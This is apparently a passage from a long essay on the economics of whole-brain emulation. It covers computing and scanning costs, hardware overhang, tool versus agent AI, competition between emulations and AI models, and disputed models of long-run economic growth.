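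This hardware could not run an emulation at 365 times human speed. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and the chips have to exchange results before the next step begins. At that speed, each step would have to finish in 0.27 millionths of a second, less than a message takes to cross the network and return. Signals in a real brain take time to travel, so the chips might be able to exchange results less often, and purpose-built chips might do better. But the largest simulation so far, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips in 2024, took about two minutes to simulate one second.

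These estimates also change the choice between running an emulation faster and running more copies, which Hanson expected to cost about the same per hour of thought. If memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, an owner should run each emulation as fast as its chips allow before paying for another copy.

If computing prices kept halving every two and a half years, an emulation would cost the same as the $200 professional in 13 to 19 years, depending on how fast it ran. It would take about 17 more years to become cheap enough for growth of 30% a year at a saving rate of 20%, or about 13 more if emulations worked three times as many hours as people. In the years between, emulations would be worth hiring for well-paid jobs but too expensive to multiply quickly, which is close to what the niche view predicts. But this phase would end as chips got cheaper.

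The computing requirement could turn out to be much lower or higher. Engineers might reduce it by training a smaller network to imitate an emulation, a process called distillation. Carlsmith's central estimate suggests room for large savings, but nobody knows how much of a person would survive distillation. Imitating someone's next few seconds of behaviour is much easier than imitating how their beliefs and memories change over years. On the other hand, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to simulate molecules and is therefore infeasible.

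### Worms, flies and mice

Researchers are far from having either the scan or the rules of cell behaviour that a human emulation needs. They have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with only 302 neurons, for nearly forty years. As of 2026, the most advanced simulation of the worm, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement but can't learn and doesn't copy any individual worm. Researchers completed a wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain in 2024 and have had some early success in simulating particular circuits. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

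Scanning a human brain looks like a very large engineering job. Twenty of the best electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times as big, so scanning one at that rate would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

Another method swells the tissue with a gel until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. With faster optics than anyone has yet used with this method, a scan might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. Laboratories would still need weeks to prepare the tissue, however many microscopes they had. The cost of the scan would matter little if the emulation were widely copied, since it would come to $4,000 per copy for a million copies.

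Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, but not how a brain rewires itself over hours and days. To see individual synapses across a whole brain, they have to cut it up or treat it chemically, so they can't then watch the same synapses change. Most simulations therefore keep the strength of each connection fixed over the long term, and so do most of the calculations in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

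An emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories. It couldn't learn a job or remember that morning's meeting, so it would make a poor employee even if it cost nothing to run. Hanson's example of a lawyer and her copies therefore depends on working rules for learning as well as cheap chips.

Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation. Max Schons, one of the report's authors, guesses that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, if researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons. He thinks a human emulation might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He says costs could easily be ten times as high, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

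### When the computers are ready first

The first emulations could be cheap if they take a long time to arrive. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses the claim that cheap hardware will lead to human-level AI within a few decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a blog post about that work, explains why it matters whether hardware or software arrives last.

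If hardware comes last, the first machine mind will take roughly all the computing power that a rich project can buy, and its owners can add copies only as fast as chips improve and factories make more of them. If software comes last, computers will have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, so researchers will be able to run many copies at once, or very fast ones, as soon as the software works. This surplus of computing power is called a hardware overhang. *Why early singularities are softer* applies the idea to emulations too, with neuroscience as the part that could arrive late. A delay in scanning would have the same effect.

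Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how large the overhang might be. He simulated 100,000 histories, randomly drawing the computing power an emulation needs, a project's budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, future computer prices, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. In each history, emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. He then calculated how many emulations $1 million would buy at that point. He assumed that emulations could compete with people at a price of roughly $1 million each.

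When hardware was the last technology to arrive, as it was in 56% of the histories, $1 million bought between a thousandth of an emulation and one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience arrived last, $1 million often bought up to a thousand emulations, and in the most extreme cases many billions. Sandberg doubts the extreme cases deserve much weight, which combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a breakthrough after decades of falling chip prices.

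The results depend on the inputs, which are mostly his own guesses. With an older set of data on computer prices, hardware came last in only 32% of cases, and in about half of all histories computers never became good enough. The model also ignores the cost of energy, although most of its emulations use far more power than a living brain.

At present prices, hardware would hold emulation back even if someone solved the scanning and the neuroscience tomorrow. The 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation cost about $600 million, so $1 million pays for a six-hundredth of an emulation. If chip prices kept halving every two and a half years, the same computing power would cost about $1.3 million in 2048, close to Sandberg's competitive price, and about $5,000 in 2068. If the scanning and the neuroscience were solved only then, enormous numbers of copies could follow the first successful emulation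 almost immediately. The $5,000 figure requires prices to keep halving for 42 years, which is far from certain.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that the order in which the required technologies arrive affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably emulate small animals long before they can afford to emulate a human, but a late breakthrough in neuroscience might surprise everyone.

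An overhang by itself would raise output once, but not its long-run growth rate. The first copies would run on existing computers, and output might jump within months. After that, the number of emulations could grow only as fast as people and emulations could build more computers or find ways to run each mind on fewer of them. The jump would be smaller than an estimate based on the price of a single chip, because the emulations' owners would be bidding against customers already using those chips.

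### Specialised machines

Cheaper computing would eventually make an emulation cheaper than a person, but not cheaper than other software, which runs on the same chips and would get cheaper too. Szabo doubts that a general mind could ever beat specialised machines on cost.

Szabo argues that a modern economy gets its wealth from extreme specialisation and has mechanised thought in the same way, one operation at a time. Mechanical calculators took over arithmetic, and later machines took over accounting and typesetting. Fast mental addition was once an admired skill, but machines now do quadrillions of additions for each one done by a person. Szabo expects AI to keep taking the form of machines that each do one thing very well and little else, and a copied brain would be mediocre next to each of them at its own task. He also questions whether a human mind is general at all, since many machines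 and animals can do things that it can't.

The history of arithmetic supports Szabo's rule, because no employer would buy an emulation to add up figures. But companies still employ accountants to decide what to add up and what the total means. The rule also fits the AI of 2026 less well than the calculators and typesetting programs Szabo had in mind. Businesses now use the same large model to draft memos, answer customers and write software. These models are not copies of anyone, but they compete across a wide range of tasks, which Szabo thought a general machine could not do.

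In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote *The Duplicator*, drew a related distinction between tool AI and agent AI while criticising the institute that became MIRI. According to his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool AI works out which action would best achieve a goal and explains its answer to the user, while an agent AI works out the action and carries it out. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his example of a tool, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but leaves the driving to him. Karnofsky was writing about safety, not growth, but if people can get most of the benefit from tools and keep the decisions for themselves, they have less reason to pay for an artificial mind of any kind.

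### The slow operator

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* uses Amdahl's law to answer both men. Suppose a job takes an hour of a tool's time and an hour of its operator's. Making the tool 100 times as fast cuts the job from two hours to just over one, with only 36 seconds of tool time left. Further improvements to the tool can save at most those 36 seconds, whereas doubling the operator's speed would save half an hour.

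People don't get faster, so a better tool makes its human operator a more serious bottleneck. Gwern argues that an emulation or a general AI only has to be slightly better than a person at using the tool, not better than the tool at its speciality. Once it is, the competition that led firms to buy the tool will also lead them to replace the operator. If someone links enough tools together that they need no operator, the combination is a general AI. Gwern defends agents at greater length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

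Gwern's example is high-speed share trading. When faulty software was losing the trading firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars, no person was supervising each trade, because a firm that waited for human approval could not have competed. This shows that firms will remove a slow human even when mistakes are very costly. But the trader's replacement was a specialised program, so the case supports Szabo about as well as it supports Gwern.

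Gwern's reply is convincing against the claim that general minds would never find a market, but less convincing as a case for emulations in particular. At $8,000 for an hour of thinking, the time saved would have to be extremely valuable. A firm looking for a faster operator could also choose any system able to do the job, so an emulation would have to beat other AI for that work too.

### Tools and agents in a growth model

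Sytsma's RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) compares a world where AI remains a tool with one where AI agents do whole jobs. In the Tool World, AI makes human researchers between 10% and 90% more productive, but people still do all the work. In the Agent World, AI systems count as additional workers and researchers, each at least as productive as a person, and investors can add more by buying computers. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations covering 2025 to 2045, varying the numbers he was least sure of.

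| | No further AI | AI as a tool | AI as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average output in 2045, compared with no further AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The table appears to support Gwern, but much of the result follows from the model's assumptions. Sytsma says that he defined the Tool World so that the size of the human population limits its growth, and that removing this limit in the Agent World naturally makes growth faster. He also treats agents and people as perfect substitutes, which rules out the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe. The model leaves out safety problems, political resistance and a direct limit on energy. He intends the Agent World as an upper bound, not a forecast.

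Across the simulations, how much faster the Agent World grew depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could run. Nobody knows that number, so Sytsma let it vary a thousandfold. In about 2% of simulations, the agents needed so much computing, and did so little with it, that the Agent World ended up slightly poorer than the Tool World. Emulations at anything like today's cost would be agents of this kind. They could do every job, but there would be too few of them to change the growth rate.

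The gains also depended heavily on the share of researchers who were agents. By 2045, economies in which agents made up more than 90% of researchers were growing at least 15 percentage points a year faster than the Tool World. The advantage was small when agents made up only 10% to 50%. In this model, a few thousand emulated scientists working alongside millions of human ones would therefore add little to growth, though Shulman's project with millions of copies might add a great deal.

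### Workers that stop being copies

Employers might not keep emulations unchanged. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, opens by suggesting that emulations would probably be obsolete before anyone could build one. It adds that anything close to an emulation would soon choose to become something else.

Alexander expected employers to impose a single-minded focus on their emulated workers, and employers would also want workers who connect directly to other software. They might also prefer a system that nobody regards as a person, because they could start and stop it without breaking the law or attracting protests. If brain models are easy to change, employers would have reason, for each of these aims, to remove whatever the job doesn't need. The workforce would then consist of brain-like software, with no recognisable copies of people.

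Owners might get a similar result by selecting among emulations instead of editing them. In *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects emulations to be able to replace human labour in almost every economic niche. He argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. If some copies accept being switched off after an hour's work and others refuse, employers will buy more of those that accept.

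How far engineers could edit an emulation depends on how well they understand the brain. Small chemical changes have large effects on people. Sedatives can stop them forming memories, antidepressants alter their emotional responses, and lack of sleep interferes with learning. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might behave like a permanently drunk person. Early editing would probably ruin many copies before it improved one, although backups would keep the owner's losses small.

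Whether the workers are still recognisable makes little difference to growth. Edited minds can also be copied, and they would probably be cheaper to run, so heavy editing would strengthen the case for fast growth. But it would remove some of the advantages that emulations have over other AI. A patient who trusts a copy of her therapist has less reason to trust a version cut down to a tenth of its size. An engineer who can redesign a mind that thoroughly may find it easier to start from an AI built for the job.

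### If AI takes the jobs first

The 2026 essay argues that this competition would leave emulations little ordinary work. At 2026 prices, a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for less than ten cents. An emulated professional who needed three hours to write it would use $24,000 to $120,000 of computing, depending on how fast the emulation ran. The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

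Comparing memos favours AI, because these models are best at writing text. The emulated professional could also phone the client, notice that the question was the wrong one and remember the answer a year later. AI still struggles with a company's older code, where knowing the system matters most. But AI would need far less progress to do that work than emulation would need to exist. Emulation is also decades of brain research away, while the essay's author expects AI to match people in every area within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

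If that is right, AI will take over the similar jobs on Hanson's plateau before the first emulation is ready. AI might then help to finish the research on emulation. The essay estimates that even a superhuman AI would need at least six months, and probably more than a year, because it would have to wait for laboratory-grown neurons to mature and then test the method on mice before scanning a person. The first emulations would enter an economy that already had as much cheap mental labour as its computers could supply.

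Emulations could run on the same chips as AI, and the owner of the chips would run whichever earned more. An emulation that was only a tenth as productive per chip as AI would therefore have no ordinary job at any wage. Its living original might still have one, because a worker doesn't have to be the best at anything to find a job. Living people can't be converted into computing power, so even beside far better machines there is always something worth paying them to do, though the wage may be low.

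Emulations would be left with work that had to be done by one particular person. A family might pay to keep a relative, or a company might want its founder's judgement. People may also trust a copy of someone they know with decisions they would not leave to AI. Emulations would then fill niches, as Szabo expected. But the economy could still grow as fast as Hanson predicted, with factories producing AI workers instead of emulations.

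This argument depends on AI continuing to improve, which on present evidence is more likely than human emulation by mid-century. The conclusion about costs could change if distillation worked very well, since a distilled emulation might run on as few chips as an AI model. Even then, it would have to compete with AI that didn't have to think like a human.

Emulations could also come first if governments halted AI short of human ability for several decades but let brain research continue. Skilled labour might then still be scarce when emulations arrived, as Hanson assumed in 1994, and chips would probably be much cheaper. The essay gives about a 1% chance that emulations turn out to be useful for safety and that countries also agree on such a halt. That is a guess about politics and concerns only safety, but a long halt to AI is the clearest route to an economy in which copied people do most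 of the work. That route would also require governments that feared AI enough to stop it to let companies copy people by the million.

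## What the history of growth shows

Inventors have transformed most industries since 1950, yet the world economy has kept growing at roughly the same rate. But over thousands of years, the growth rate has changed enormously. Hanson describes both facts in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article. People who think emulations would only fill niches can cite the first, and people who think they would speed up growth can cite the second.

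### Foragers, farmers and industry

Hanson divides the human past into three eras, each with a roughly constant doubling time.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Growth compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | About 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 so far | About 60 times as fast |

The foraging figure comes from population estimates of about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and about 4 million people when farming began. Each change of era took less time than one doubling took in the era before.

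If the next jump is as large as the last two, Hanson expects output to double in a week to a month. His own figures give a slower result, because dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. The range of a week to a month fits better with his earlier estimate that the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of about six years.

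He is vaguer about the date. The industrial economy has already doubled more times than either earlier economy did, so another change looks overdue. But animal brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial economy also doubles that many times, the change would come around 2075.

Hanson attributes each jump in the growth rate to some extremely rare innovation, but admits that nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution happened. He thinks fire, writing, computers and plastics did not change the growth rates of their eras.

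The economist Arnold Kling doubts that anyone can build a brain emulation. But when a reader asked what a monthly doubling of the economy could mean, Kling (2008) replied that the growth of the past 50 years would have looked just as ridiculous in 1500. Another reader objected that earlier jumps started from almost nothing, so large percentage gains were easier then. This objection is fair for foragers but weaker for the farming economy of 1700, which already had cities, ships and banks.

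### How Hanson fitted the eras

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so economic historians estimate it by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per person. For the distant past, they put income at little more than people needed to survive. Bradford DeLong built such a series going back to one million BC. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits a model to 54 data points from a modified version of DeLong's series.

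Hanson treated world output as the sum of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate. The slowest part starts out largest. A faster part starts out tiny, overtakes it much later and then sets the growth rate of the whole. He chose the starting sizes and growth rates that gave the smallest squared errors, measured in logarithms. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out the model's odd implication that the industrial economy was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago but was too small to notice.

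The best fit needed four parts, one of which doubled every 58 years. Hanson could not match that part to any real era and thought it only smoothed the change from farming to industry. So he tried a second version with three parts and an extra number that sets how suddenly each change happens.

| | Four parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years |
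| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Next doubling time, if an earlier jump repeats | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

The two versions fit the past almost equally well, but the longest doubling time allowed by the four-part version is about 90 times the longest allowed by the other, because the four-part version splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps. Both versions also count a jump from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human numbers, which was not a change in any economy, and without that jump the forecast is based on two events.

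Hanson became more cautious as he revised the paper. In May 2000, he wrote that if one took the model seriously, it was "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era might appear in that time.

He also tested the method by fitting both versions to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. Output rose 37-fold. The four-part version predicted a 35-fold rise, and the three-part version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. But industrialisation was well under way by 1900, so this tests whether the model can follow a speed-up that has already begun. A harder test would be to predict the Industrial Revolution from data up to 1600.

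### Steady growth since 1950

The same IEEE Spectrum article contains the best evidence against Hanson's forecast. Hanson looked at economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world output from 1950 to 2003 and found relatively steady growth. Despite enormous technical change, he could not link any short burst of growth to a particular technology, including computers.

Hanson thinks the world economy should progress more smoothly than any other human system, because most gains come from many small improvements by the people who build and use things, and the world economy has the most parts to improve.

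Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2023) that productivity rises by a similar amount each year, whereas standard theory assumes a similar percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. He finds that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon again find in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026) that this model beats the standard one across countries and periods. If they are right, technology has raised the yearly gain several times, but the last increase came before the first electronic computers.

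Thousands of inventions have left the growth rate unchanged and perhaps two have changed it, so a sceptic can argue that any given invention is very unlikely to do so. Hanson counts eras instead, and finds that both of the completed ones gave way to one with much faster growth, which suggests that something will eventually change the rate again. Someone who expects emulations to do it therefore has to explain why they would be an exception among inventions.

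Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that investors race to be first, so they start each project as soon as it is barely worthwhile. A technology that makes some good projects even better mostly makes people start them sooner. To raise growth quickly, a technology has to improve the worst project that anyone in the world still funds, which means improving almost everything. Even free electricity generation would not do this, he thought, because most of what customers pay for electricity covers delivery.

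He concluded that no single technology was likely to do it. But within months he had drafted his model of machine intelligence, in which machines can do almost any job and so improve almost every project. The sceptical essay and the model are consistent, as long as emulations can do almost any job.

### The forecasts of 1998

Hanson's essay on investment also contained a forecast. In its model, growth takes off when savings, adjusted for benefits that go to people other than the investor, approach 100% of what the economy could invest. The share at any date is:

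adjusted savings = total growth ÷ (3% + growth per person)

The 3% is the rate at which people typically discount the future. The table gives Hanson's estimates up to 1995. The last row is calculated by applying his formula to the growth forecast for 2026, assuming population still grows about 1% a year, as it did in 2020.

| Year | Growth per person | Population growth | Total growth | Adjusted savings |
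|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 13% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 34% |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 50% |
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 68% |
| 2026 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 61% |

Between 1905 and 1995, the share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 100% in about 2155. Hanson put the change roughly a century and a half away, around 2150. That date is too distant to check, but the share has since fallen, mainly because population growth has slowed.

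Four days after the essay's date of 1 June 1998, Hanson (1998) used the sequence of past eras to suggest a much earlier change in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to an email list. He wrote that within about 50 years the economy might move to a doubling time of between one month and four years. In his paper on machine intelligence, he used the same historical trends to give a median date of around 2025 for a doubling time of one to two years, and warned of "large uncertainties".

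Output that doubles every one to two years grows by about 41% to 100% a year. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2026 figures for global growth, which are 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At those rates, output doubles in 20 to 23 years. Growth was a little faster before the pandemic, averaging 3.7% between 2000 and 2019, according to NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026).

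Hanson's preferred three-part model also does not match actual growth. In it, the fastest-growing part of the economy overtakes the rest in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.7% in 2026.

A missed median date should reduce confidence in a forecast without ruling it out. Suppose someone in 1998 gave equal odds to Hanson's projection and to a rival forecast of no speed-up. Under the projection, the speed-up had an even chance of arriving by 2025. Since it didn't arrive, that person's confidence in the projection should fall from 50% to about 33%. The miss is evidence against extending old trends, but much weaker evidence against Hanson's model of copied workers, because copied workers don't exist yet.

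AI spending has started to raise world growth slightly. The IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast by 0.1 of a percentage point between July and October, largely because of investment in AI infrastructure. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports the IMF's view that the world economy is neither simply slowing nor accelerating, since the AI boom is helping to offset the effects of war in the Middle East. Most of that boost comes from building data centres, so it is weak evidence of how much their work will eventually add to output.

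### Curves that reach infinity

Some researchers think the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy rather than jumping between separate eras. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with this pattern to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed.

Roodman, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a more careful version to world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for wear and tear, his equation is:

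yearly growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

Each doubling then takes only 68% as long as the one before. The last doubling of world output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The next would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and infinitely many doublings would occur within about 41 years, by 2060. In Roodman's full model, growth recovers from its recent weakness, so the median date is earlier, in 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

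Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the model leaves out something, such as limited natural resources, that will matter before then. Growth might still rise a lot first, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might collapse.

The model also fits recent history poorly. Output in the nineteenth century was higher than it predicts, and since 1960 growth has fallen further and further behind its predictions. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century lags far behind the long-run trend. Roodman's median date for the predicted explosion was 2031 using data up to 2000 and 2047 using data up to 2019, so over those 19 years the explosion went from 31 years away to 28.

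A reader of *Modeling the human trajectory*, Roodman's summary of his work, argued that models of early growth usually stop working at some point, and that Roodman's stopped when richer people no longer had more children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* replies that the slowdown in births is why growth has not accelerated since about 1880. Davidson uses the same explanation for both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years.

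If that is correct, copying emulations would restart the process, as Karnofsky argues. But the theory also implies that progress should have slowed as American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, whereas income per person grew steadily throughout. A growing share of people working in research may have made up for the slower population growth, but that share can't rise forever.

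### How reliable the old figures are

All these curves depend on figures that may be badly wrong. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that the population estimates Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also found very little support in archaeological data for a growth rate that rose in proportion to output over thousands of years. A single change in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fitted the data at least as well.

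Roodman found problems in DeLong's series, which Hanson used. DeLong estimated ancient incomes by assuming that the link between income and population growth from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War also held over the previous million years. In his estimates, income per person rises between AD 1 and 1000, whereas in Maddison's later estimates it falls slightly. DeLong also added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but made no such allowance for earlier centuries.

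Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest population figures with newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC. Roodman noticed that multiplying the area and population density in the paper behind that estimate gives 9.65 million, and its author readily agreed that there was probably a mistake. If the higher figure were right, there would have been more people then than when farming began, and the steady growth of the foraging era would disappear.

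Hanson's 250,000-year doubling time is less fragile than this suggests, because it depends only on the first and last figures. An older estimate of 125,000 people a million years ago gives a doubling time of about 200,000 years. But an average over such a long period can't show that growth was steady. The population might have barely changed for most of the era and then risen quickly near the end.

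Roodman checked his results by raising or lowering all the early figures together, changing the oldest the most. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is reassuring if the estimates are all too high or all too low, but less so if one important figure is wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, accepted that a 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 could remove the apparent speed-up in growth between the period before that date and the 1,500 years after it.

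Christiano still preferred a model of gradual acceleration. Growth clearly sped up in stages after 1500, the period with the best data, and a model with a few eras of constant growth fits those centuries badly. A three-era model also has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He conceded that weak growth in recent decades counts against his view.

In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above zero leads to an explosion. He also argued that a curve means little without a clear rule for how large its errors can be, since any data would fit if the errors could be large enough. His own model fell short by this rule, because when he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. He therefore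 thinks growth may well speed up in episodes, all of which may be in the past.

In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky, whose argument uses this history, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. That seems about right for the last 500 years, but it seems to overstate the fit for the 10,000 years before that.

### How much a doubter should change their mind

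Even Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and farming probably raised the growth rate before that. The claim that growth rates never change is therefore a bad reason to doubt that emulations would speed up growth.

The population also grew during both jumps. Almost all growth in the farming era was growth in the number of people, and population growth more than tripled between 1750 and 1995 as industry spread. Computers made people more productive without adding to their number. Emulations would add workers directly, so they would resemble farming and industry in the way that matters most in Karnofsky's loop. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Garfinkel thinks models of this kind overstate how much early growth came from new ideas.

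A doubter who gave emulations a one-in-twenty chance of lastingly raising the growth rate might reasonably raise that to one in ten on this evidence. A much higher estimate would need an argument about emulations themselves, because two past jumps can't show which invention will cause a third. The record gives very little support to doubling times of weeks, which come from assuming that the next jump will be as large as the last two. Hanson's own four-part model also allows a doubling time of four years.
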